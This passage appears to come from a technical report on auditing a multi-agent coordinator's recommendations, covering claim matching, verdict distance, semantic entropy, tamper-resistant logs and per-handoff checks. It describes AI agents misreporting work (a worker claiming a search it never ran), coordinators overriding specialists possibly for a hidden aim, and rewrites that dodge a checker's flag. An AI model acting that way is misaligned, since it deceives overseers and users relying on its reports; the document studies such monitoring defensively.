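Precision over all claims was only 0.45 when the reference was a clinician's much shorter summary, which had 1,573 claims to the agent's 4,322. When Blondeel and colleagues compared the agent's claims with the patients' notes instead, 96.3 per cent had support. Most of the rest were inferences from several notes, which the test couldn't confirm because it compared each claim with one note at a time. Even a claim-level measure can therefore be badly misleading if it uses the wrong reference, and the right one for a coordinator is the list of permitted inputs.

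The evidence for TBFact comes from one specialist, not from the coordinator. TBFact's entailment verdicts matched those of medically trained annotators in 88 per cent of cases. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well the coordinator combined the agents' outputs in simulated conversations. The scores ranged from 3 to 5 and averaged 3.7, but these ratings don't identify wrong claims.

### One faithfulness score for the whole text

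A faithfulness score estimates how well a text as a whole agrees with its sources. Two of the scores that Sinha tested show how much the method of combining matters:

> embedding score = 1 − the highest similarity between the whole answer and any source document

> entailment score = 1 − the support for the worst-supported sentence

The embedding score dilutes one false sentence among all the others. The entailment score depends only on the worst sentence, so it is much closer to claim matching, but it still needs a good entailment model. Sinha's entailment model was too weak, and the combined detector described earlier failed because it gave unfaithful and faithful answers from ChatGPT almost the same average score (0.332 and 0.302).

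These scores can also change when the facts haven't. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) edited summaries without changing their meaning, and the scores from every metric it tested changed to some degree. A coordinator that starts writing in a different style after a model update could therefore set off an alarm without making any new errors.

RAGAS, a set of metrics for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, checks claims individually but reports one faithfulness score per answer. An answer with two unsupported claims out of ten scores 0.8, which passes a threshold of 0.7. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) applied that threshold to 400 answers that experts had confirmed were unfaithful, and RAGAS flagged only 36.8 per cent. Averaging doesn't explain all the misses, since Guo attributes 38 per cent of them to answers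 that drew on the model's training instead of the documents, 29 per cent to selective emphasis and 21 per cent to faulty reasoning from sound premises.

A single score also can't show which part of a system is at fault. If the score were the quality of the specialists' work times the quality of the coordinator's, 0.54 could mean 0.9 × 0.6 or 0.6 × 0.9. Guo proves more generally that no single continuous score can distinguish faults in two or more stages, and that a system with k stages needs at least k independent scores. One score may still be enough to decide whether to accept an answer.

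Guo also tested whether separate scores help people find faults, by asking 32 practitioners to identify two that Guo had planted in a retrieval system. Nine of the 11 who saw a separate score for each stage found both (81.8 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 98), compared with three of the 11 who saw scores that mixed the stages (27.3 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 61) and four of the ten who saw no scores. Separate scores probably help, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

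In another study, 24 people saw a single combined score and then separate scores, and the share who found both faults rose from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone saw the scores in that order. Both studies compared aggregate metrics with each other, so they don't show whether a list of flagged claims would help more. They do suggest that a developer should report specialists' errors, the coordinator's unsupported rate and its coverage separately.

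### Distance between verdicts

If each specialist also gives a verdict on the main question, a developer can compare these verdicts with the coordinator's. With +1 for "buy", −1 for "don't buy" and 0 for no view, the distance in one run is:

> distance = V − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ÷ n

V is the coordinator's verdict and v₁ to vₙ are the specialists'. If three specialists all advise against a purchase and the coordinator recommends it, the distance is 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. The sign matters when averaging over many runs, because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out while consistent disagreement in one direction does not.

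Imagine a coordinator that has written recommendations on 100 possible purchases. The specialists unanimously opposed 20 of them, unanimously favoured 30 and were split on the rest. The coordinator recommended nine of the 20 that every specialist opposed, citing only true statements about price and warranty. It rejected none of the 30 that they all favoured.

Claim matching passes all nine recommendations. But if nine overrides fell at random among the 50 unanimous cases, all nine would favour buying only about once in 15,000 times. The overrides almost certainly have a common cause, which could be a hidden aim or just a prompt that stresses low prices.

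A single override is much weaker evidence, because the coordinator may be right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) counts an override whenever the final answer differs from the majority vote. On trivia questions on which the agents disagreed, a trained auditor overrode the majority 25.6 per cent of the time, and 38.8 per cent of those overrides were right. An ordinary LLM judge overrode it 45.7 per cent of the time, and a smaller share of its overrides were right.

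Those methods choose among the agents' answers, so when the agents are unanimous, they can only return the shared answer. A coordinator that writes freely can give a different one, sometimes for good reason. In *ORCH* (2026), a merging agent reads the other agents' written analyses and may pick an option that none of them chose, for instance because each had ruled out different alternatives.

Verdicts are also hard to compare when the specialists do different jobs. In the software purchase, a "yes" from Finance would mean only that the cost is acceptable, and one serious objection from Security could rightly outweigh it. The clearest warning sign is therefore a coordinator that repeatedly overrides its specialists when they all agree.

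### Variation across repeated runs

A developer can also run the coordinator several times on the same material and see whether its answer changes. Comparing the wording would exaggerate the differences, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings. They sample several answers and group those that entail each other. The simplest version of their measure, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, needs only the texts:

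> semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all ten runs recommend buying, 0.61 if seven do and three don't, and 0.69 if the runs split evenly. The developer can test only the coordinator by keeping the specialists' reports fixed and repeating just the final writing, since rerunning the whole system would add variation from the specialists.

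Farquhar and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of tasks and models (the models are all now old), and entropy based on wording averaged 0.691. For longer texts, they split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. If the answers to "Does the agreement with A carry an exit fee?" keep changing, the coordinator's original claim was probably a guess.

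The grouping can cause false alarms. In one example, some answers gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method put them in different groups, so consistent answers looked uncertain.

A more serious weakness is that an error repeated in every run has an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with systematic errors, and training can make models more repetitive. Liu (2026) found in *The Alignment Tax* that ten sampled answers all fell into one group for 40 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On those questions, semantic entropy was no better than guessing. With Qwen3-14B, all the answers fell into one group on 28.5 per cent of questions for the version trained to follow instructions and 1.0 per cent for the base version. The rate was much lower in some other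 model families.

Each specialist can also give the same verdict on every run and still disagree with the others. *CoE* (2026) points out that entropy measured within one model misses this disagreement, so repeated runs can't replace comparing the specialists' verdicts.

Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, tested variation among a specialist's sampled answers as a warning signal in a working system. Their coordinator measured the answers' semantic entropy and how tightly their embeddings clustered. When entropy was high or clustering was loose, the coordinator could revise the prompt or consult another specialist. Accuracy rose from 19 to 41 per cent on TruthfulQA but fell from 68 to 54 per cent on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. Knowlton and colleagues conclude that the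 method helps when a specialist's answer is vague or unstable, but not when the evidence is missing or wrong.

### Behaviour over many runs

Behavioural indices describe how a coordinator works instead of what it concludes. *Agent Drift* (2026) combines 12 measures into a weighted Agent Stability Index. One of them counts how many changes it takes to turn one run's sequence of tool calls into another's. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, calculate the entropy of the coordinator's choice of which agent to use next:

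> scheduling entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of choosing agent i. The entropy is 2 bits if the coordinator is equally likely to choose any of four specialists, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A sudden change in an index like this shows that the coordinator's behaviour has changed, but its recommendations may be better or worse as a result.

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) reports a case in which such indices changed while task output scores didn't. The study covered 365 runs, each with five agents. Some groups had a visible leader, some had a coordinator that the other agents didn't know about, and some had neither. The agents discussed a coercive scenario in 180 runs and reviewed a software specification in the other 185.

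Fukui's main index, calculated from the discussions, is:

> dissociation index = z(share of private messages) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Each z is the number of standard deviations a run lies from the average. Among groups with extensive ethical instructions, the index was about one standard deviation higher with a hidden coordinator than with a visible leader. In the software reviews, all 125 groups given a faulty specification found at least one of its three planted errors, whatever their structure.

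Fukui's study only weakly supports its conclusion that tests of output alone can miss important changes in a system. The index is based on keyword counts that nobody systematically compared with human judgements, and the confirmatory runs used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The index and the task results also come from different tasks, so no run shows a high index alongside good output. The hidden coordinator's prompt told it that the other agents couldn't directly see its statements, which may alone explain why it sent more private messages.

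The perfect task score is doubtful too, because it also depended on keywords. All 60 control runs, which had no planted errors, still produced keyword hits, though words related to the two technical errors were much rarer there. Nearly every group found every error, so the task was too easy to reveal any harm. Fukui didn't compare the coordinators' claims with other agents' reports, so the study can't show whether a high index predicts unsupported claims.

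### Four cases

The false cost and the nine overrides can each be detected by only one of the two methods, but both methods can catch a larger failure. Suppose the contracts specialist crashes and the coordinator invents a page of contract terms. Claim matching finds no support for the terms, the text's similarity to the reports drops, and the terms probably change from run to run.

Both kinds of check miss a specialist's error that everyone accepts, such as the misread price of B's boxes. Claim matching passes the price because it matches the specialist's report. The metrics also miss the error if the other specialists advise switching because of the low price, since the verdicts then agree and every new recommendation from the same reports gives the same figure.

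| Case | Claim matching | Aggregate metrics |
|---|---|---|
| One false cost in a long recommendation | Catches it | Similarity barely moves |
| Repeated overrides of unanimous specialists, using only true statements | Misses it | Verdict distance catches it |
| A page of invented contract terms | Catches it | Similarity and variation catch it |
| A specialist's misread price, faithfully repeated | Misses it | Miss it |

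### Combining the two

A developer can flag a recommendation if either claim matching or the metric flags it, flag it only if both do, or use a metric that takes little compute to choose which recommendations go to claim matching. The table compares these options using invented rates. Claim matching misses 10 per cent of faulty recommendations and flags 20 per cent of sound ones, while the metric misses 40 per cent of faulty recommendations and flags 10 per cent of sound ones. The figures are based on one recommendation in ten being faulty and the two detectors making independent errors.

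| Rule | Faulty recommendations missed | Sound recommendations flagged | Recommendations that need claim matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim matching alone | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Flag on either | 4% | 28% | 100% |
| Flag on both | 46% | 2% | 15% |
| Metric selects, at a looser threshold | 19% | 8% | 45% |

The same logic applies to the last two rows, where a recommendation gets a flag only if the metric picks it out and claim matching then finds a fault. In the last row, the developer has loosened the metric's threshold, so it misses only 10 per cent of faulty recommendations but picks out 40 per cent of sound ones.

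The biggest problem with requiring both flags is that each detector misses faults the other catches, which the assumption of independence ignores. Similarity misses nearly every isolated false number, and claim matching misses every override that rests on true statements, so requiring both flags would miss almost all faults of either kind. Of these rules, only flagging when either detector does can catch both kinds, but it raises more false alarms.

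Requiring both flags makes more sense when two detectors look for the same fault. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, a second judge re-examined claims that an automatic verifier had flagged. It confirmed 234 of the 284 flags that human reviewers judged correct and rejected 122 of the 235 that they judged wrong. Keeping only the confirmed flags would raise the share of correct flags from 55 to 67 per cent but lose 18 per cent of the correct ones.

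Using a metric to select which recommendations to check saves money only if the metric is cheap. Similarity costs almost nothing, but semantic entropy from ten runs requires writing the recommendation ten times, which could cost more than checking its claims. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) used a very cheap score to send only 10 per cent of inputs to an expensive detector, and preserved most of that detector's accuracy. But the selection method that Do Rosario and Atef tested did no better than chance, as described earlier. They also found that setting the threshold on the same data used for scoring inflated the combination's accuracy from 74.10 to 75.82. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends evaluating the whole routing process for important decisions, since good results for each part don't guarantee a good combination.

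Relying on disagreement between specialists to decide when to check a recommendation can backfire. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates the effect for nine agents that vote yes or no. Each agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time in ordinary cases, but in one case in ten they share misleading evidence and are wrong far more often. A verifier that errs 2 per cent of the time can replace the majority's verdict in about a quarter of cases.

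In calculations on artificial votes, if the misleading evidence makes each agent wrong 80 per cent of the time, checking the closest votes leaves 7.93 per cent of final verdicts wrong, compared with 9.06 per cent for random checks. At 90 per cent, random checks do better, leaving 9.41 per cent wrong compared with 9.98 per cent for checking the closest votes. At that rate, unanimous votes are wrong 24 per cent of the time, and choosing checks by their expected benefit, which puts unanimous votes first, cuts the error to 6.73 per cent. The verifier in these calculations can correct evidence that all the agents share, but claim matching can't, because it doesn't check the reports themselves.

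Some randomly chosen recommendations should also go to claim matching, whichever metric is used to select the others. The random sample shows how many faults the metric misses.

None of these studies tests claim matching together with verdict distance or a behavioural index on a coordinator's recommendations. Studies that combine methods pair one claim checker with another, or a score that takes little compute with one that takes more, and they usually test them on single answers. A proper test would need recommendations from many runs, with human labels for unsupported claims and separate labels for verdicts that the reports don't justify. Without the verdict labels, researchers couldn't tell justified overrides from harmful ones.

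## Where should the check sit, and what should follow a flag?

Claim matching and verdict distance both compare the recommendation with what the specialists reported. The checker therefore has to get the reports directly from the specialists, or from a log that the coordinator can't edit. Suppose the coordinator in the software purchase summarises Security's report as "penetration testing: no problems" and gives the checker that summary. The check would accept the claim that the software passed its penetration test.

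### Keeping the reports

The software that runs the agents is the natural place to keep the log, because it already carries every message. Wang and colleagues rate an agent's statements about its own work, such as the citations it generates, as the weakest kind of record. The log shows which reports the coordinator received, but not which ones the coordinator relied on. Finding that out takes an experiment, such as running the coordinator again with one report removed.

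Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of logging systems and found no mention of protection against later changes to the logs. Without that protection, readers have to trust whoever holds the log. A developer can store a digest of each report (a short code computed from the text, which comes out different if the text is edited) where the coordinator can't change it.

| What to store | Why the check needs it |
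|---|---|
| The report, as the specialist returned it | Matching compares claims with this text |
| Its author | Some claims are about who reported what |
| The time it arrived | The coordinator may have written its answer earlier |
| The coordinator's instruction to the specialist | A report that only repeats the instruction is circular support |
| The version | The specialist may have revised the report after the coordinator read it |
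| The specialist's tool calls and their results | They show whether the specialist did the work it reports |

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives an example in which a check needs the tool calls as well as the worker's report. A worker agent reported a comprehensive search and named the historian Alexis Peri as matching a condition about seven talks, but the record contained no tool calls for such a search. The main agent adopted the match, added details about Peri's education and acknowledgments, and presented all of this as confirmed. Peri may well be the right person, but a check against the worker's report alone would pass the claim about the talks, because only the missing tool calls show that it has no visible basis.

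Identifiers make matching easier. Rasheed and colleagues propose giving one to every source, reasoning step and claim, and storing the links between them. In the software purchase, Security could label its finding about the missing test result "S3", and the coordinator could attach "S3" to any sentence based on it. The matcher would then start with the passage labeled "S3", and ordinary software could reject a label that doesn't exist. The coordinator can still attach the wrong label, so the matcher has to check whether the passage supports the claim and, if it doesn't, search the other reports.

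### One check at the end, or one at every handoff

A single check on the final recommendation takes the least work and tests exactly what the user will read. But by then, an unsupported claim may already have shaped other agents' work. Rasheed and colleagues argue for checking during the writing for this reason, though their position paper doesn't test the idea.

The most detailed test of checks at every handoff comes from Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*. They first measured how far one false claim spreads in groups of three or four agents built with six common frameworks. They planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five of the six, every agent had adopted the claim by the end.

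Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in two frameworks with a coordinator and workers, LangGraph and CrewAI. When they planted it in the coordinator, the infection rate was 100 per cent in both. When they planted it in a worker, the rate was 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. The coordinator stopped most of the workers' false claims from spreading.

Their model of the spread gives a condition under which a false claim initially gains ground:

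> β × λ > δ

Here β is the chance that, in one round of messages, an agent adopts the claim from another agent that holds it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it again. The factor λ depends on who reads whose messages. For a coordinator that exchanges messages with n specialists, λ is √n, so a claim spreads more easily in a larger team. In LangGraph runs with three workers and no defence, β was 0.42 and δ was 0.08, so the left side is 0.73 and the right side is 0.08.

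Their defence is a layer of software that intercepts every message between agents:

1. A language model splits the message into claims.
2. An entailment model compares each claim with a graph that records where earlier claims came from and how they depend on each other. The graph marks claims as confirmed or unverified, and only confirmed ones count as evidence.
3. A claim that the confirmed ones entail passes. A claim that contradicts them is blocked.
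4. The treatment of all other claims depends on the mode. "Speed" passes them on with a warning and stores them as unverified. "Balanced" looks for outside evidence if the claim comes from an influential agent, such as a coordinator. "Strict" does so for every such claim.
5. If the layer blocks any claim, it returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes whatever still conflicts and sends the rest.

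To test the layer, Xie and colleagues inserted one false claim into a message. They stated it plainly or presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix. They used three frameworks and 60 tasks, and ran each combination twice. The table gives averages, including token use (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

| Defence | Final output free of the false claim | Output also usable | Tokens per usable run | Time per usable run |
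|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

In a separate test, runs with no defence averaged 7,365 tokens and 41 seconds. Checking every handoff therefore multiplied token use by very roughly three to eight.

These averages overstate performance for a system with a coordinator. In LangGraph, the only framework of that type in this test, Speed kept the output clean in 58.3 per cent of runs when the false claim looked like company policy. When the claim looked like a security fix, each of the three modes kept the output clean in 76.7 per cent of runs. Averaged over the three kinds of message, Balanced did about as well in LangGraph as Strict (86 and 85 per cent).

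Xie and colleagues also tested the layer without blocking and rewriting. Only 3.1 per cent of outputs were clean, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence, even though a run used 34,991 tokens, nearly five times as many as without the layer. A flag between agents is therefore nearly worthless if it doesn't stop anything, but a flag on a final recommendation could still be useful because a person may read it.

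The experiment used planted claims rather than claims a coordinator had added on its own, and the layer verified doubtful claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. In ordinary use, nearly every new finding from a specialist would start as doubtful, since no confirmed claim entails it yet. The specialist's own tool results are the obvious evidence to verify it against, which is another reason to store them.

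For most systems it makes sense to log every handoff but run the full check only on the final recommendation. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, the coordinator was the largest source of errors in the final text, so the check on the final recommendation is the one to keep if the budget covers only one. It also makes sense to check a specialist's report separately at the handoff if other agents will build on it, or if the system will act on it before anyone reads the recommendation.

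### Responses to a flag

In the earlier example of a 40-claim recommendation with four unsupported claims, half of the flags were false alarms. Automatically deleting every flagged claim would therefore remove as many sound claims as unsupported ones. A developer has several other options.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | No advice depends on it | The advice stays after its reason has gone |
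| Rewrite it | The reports support a narrower claim | The new wording is too vague to check |
| Label it as the coordinator's inference | The reader can judge the step | An invented fact passes as an inference |
| Ask the specialist again | Someone can still find the answer | A leading question produces circular support |
| Send it to a person | Important advice depends on it | Too many flags for anyone to read properly |
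| Block the recommendation | Someone might act before a review | False alarms cause delays |

The three flagged claims in the software purchase need different responses. No report mentions a budget, so the coordinator should ask the company for the figure or write "if the budget allows $1.2 million". It should also ask Security whether a penetration test result has arrived and, until one has, report that the vendor supplied none. It can delete the claim that all three specialists find the risk acceptable, since nobody asked them. But that claim was one of the reasons for buying, so the coordinator then has to reconsider its advice too.

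Labelling a claim as an inference is honest only if the coordinator actually inferred it. "The coordinator infers that the new boxes reduced complaints" shows readers where the causal claim came from and lets them judge the evidence. But if the coordinator made up a test result, writing "The coordinator infers that the software passed its test" would make the invention look respectable.

The simplest way to get a rewrite is to give the coordinator its flagged claims and have it try again. How well this works depends on the model. In the self-correction test by Jang and colleagues, one model halved its factual contradictions and another showed no measurable improvement.

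### Asking the specialists again

*Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations* (Diefenbacher, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calls its specialists back. It helps particle physicists set up simulations in a program called MadGraph. A coordinator puts questions to around forty specialists, called consultants, and assembles the answer from their replies. The consultants mark each recorded claim by how directly MadGraph's source code supports it, and the coordinator must verify or openly hedge any claim without such support.

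A user can also request a review of the finished setup. The coordinator then calls each consultant again without the earlier conversation, so that the consultant can't simply repeat its previous reasoning. If MadGraph can test a claim, the system runs it and compares the output with the result expected from physics. Otherwise, an agent derives the claim again from the source code, or a reviewing agent checks the physics or mathematics.

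Diefenbacher and colleagues tested the system on five questions designed to produce simulations that run without errors but compute the wrong thing. They ran each question ten times with Qwen3.6-27B. The model alone was correct in 11 of the 50 runs. It was correct in 24 with the consultants, and in 27 when the consultants also had notes from earlier training. The researchers didn't measure the recall step separately, so the only support for it is the argument that it should help.

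That logic also depends on how the coordinator words the question. "Please confirm that the software passed its penetration test" invites agreement even in a fresh context, whereas "Did the vendor supply a penetration-test result? Quote the passage" doesn't reveal which answer the coordinator wants. The specialist also needs its original documents, because without them it can only guess again.

A second system combines follow-up questions with labels. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator at Nokia Bell Labs that diagnoses faults in telecom equipment. Its three specialists search old support tickets, system logs and technical documents. Before the coordinator's report is written, a language model extracts five to ten claims from each specialist's output and copies out the passage that best supports each claim. Software then checks that at least 60 per cent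 of the passage's words occur in that output. This catches invented error codes, but it would accept a passage with a missing "not".

Claims with good evidence get the label "verified". The rest get "unverified", and the writing prompt requires cautious wording for them. A judge model then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how well the evidence supports it. If any score is 3 or lower, the coordinator sends the specialists two to four new questions and revises the report. The loop runs for at most five rounds.

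### When a rewrite hides the problem

ASTRA's loop made reports less specific without making them more accurate. Javaji and colleagues followed 674 tickets through five rounds, with a separate model scoring each version out of 5 against engineers' analyses. The average score for technical depth fell from 4.36 to 3.86 after the first revision and ended at 3.83. Accuracy fell from 2.72 to 2.63, while completeness rose from 4.26 to 4.36. Technical depth fell in 47.2 per cent of reports and rose in 10.5 per cent.

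Javaji and colleagues explain that the writing model tended to replace error codes and parameter values with general explanations as it filled gaps in coverage. They never compared the model's scores with engineers' ratings, but a drop this large in the same set of tickets is unlikely to be noise. Invented technical details were rare, with fewer than ten cases among the 396 least accurate of the 987 reports. There was no version of ASTRA without the labels to compare with, so it's unclear how much the labels helped.

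The same drift could defeat a claim check. If the check flags "The software passed its penetration test", the coordinator might replace it with "The software's security has received attention". Almost any report from Security would support that, so the flag disappears and the unsupported rate falls, but the reader may still conclude that the software is safe.

To catch this, the checker can keep the flagged claim and test whether it and its replacement entail each other. If the old claim entails the new one but the new one doesn't entail the old, the rewrite is weaker. A weaker claim is sometimes the right repair. For example, cutting "which the vendor has fixed" from a sentence about two flaws leaves a claim that Security's report supports. The log should therefore list what each rewrite dropped, so that a person can see whether it mattered. The reverse check described earlier also helps,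 because it would show that the missing test result still hadn't reached the recommendation.

### When the logs are missing

Sometimes only the final text survives, for instance because someone pasted it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, describe a way to recover which agent wrote which passage. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the tokens it can choose. A reader won't notice the shift, but an auditor who holds all the keys can add up its traces:

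> score of agent a at position t = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_w) ÷ w

Each x measures how well one of the w tokens starting at position t fits agent a's key. The auditor divides the text wherever the highest-scoring agent changes.

In transcripts from teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Language models working from the text alone got at most about 32 per cent right. Nian and colleagues also tested whether the method helps to find the agent responsible for a failure. An existing technique found that agent in 54 per cent of cases when the transcript included the agents' names, in 4 per cent when it didn't, and in 24 per cent when the names were recovered from the keys.

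The agents have to use their keys while they write, so the method can't help with text from a system that never had keys. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and Nian and colleagues don't address agents that forge or suppress it.

A recommendation poses a further problem because the coordinator writes all of it. Nearly every passage would carry the coordinator's key, including accurate paraphrases of the reports. The method could confirm that the coordinator wrote a sentence, but checking whether any report supported it would still require the reports.

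### The number of model calls

The cost of a check depends mainly on how many times it calls a model. This estimate assumes a recommendation that makes 40 claims in eight paragraphs and draws on five reports, which all fit in one prompt. It also assumes about seven flags, as in the earlier example.

| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| Extract the claims, one call per paragraph | 8 |
| Test the claims against their original sentences, one call per paragraph | 8 |
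| Match each claim to all five reports at once | 40 |
| For each flag, get a second verdict, ask a specialist and check the new claim | 21 |
| Rewrite the recommendation once | 1 |
| Total | 78 |

If each report contained 12 findings, checking the reports at the handoff as well would add 65 calls, bringing the total to 143. Five of those calls would extract the findings, and 60 would match them to the specialists' tool results. A reverse check for omissions could reuse the extracted findings and would add 60 calls, for a total of 203.

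The number of calls depends heavily on how the matcher reads the reports. If it scores each claim against each report separately, which avoids some errors with long texts, the 40 matching calls become 200. Repeated revision adds relatively few calls. Each round of ASTRA's loop takes five to seven (a judgement, a plan, two to four questions and a rewrite), plus whatever the specialists need to answer the questions.

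At the price per claim given earlier for GPT-6 Astra, the 40 matching calls would cost about 36 cents, and 203 calls of similar length would cost about $1.80. Questions to specialists could cost much more, because a specialist may have to search again. They also take longer. The matching calls can all run at once, but the rewrite must wait for the specialists' answers, and the final check must wait for the rewrite.
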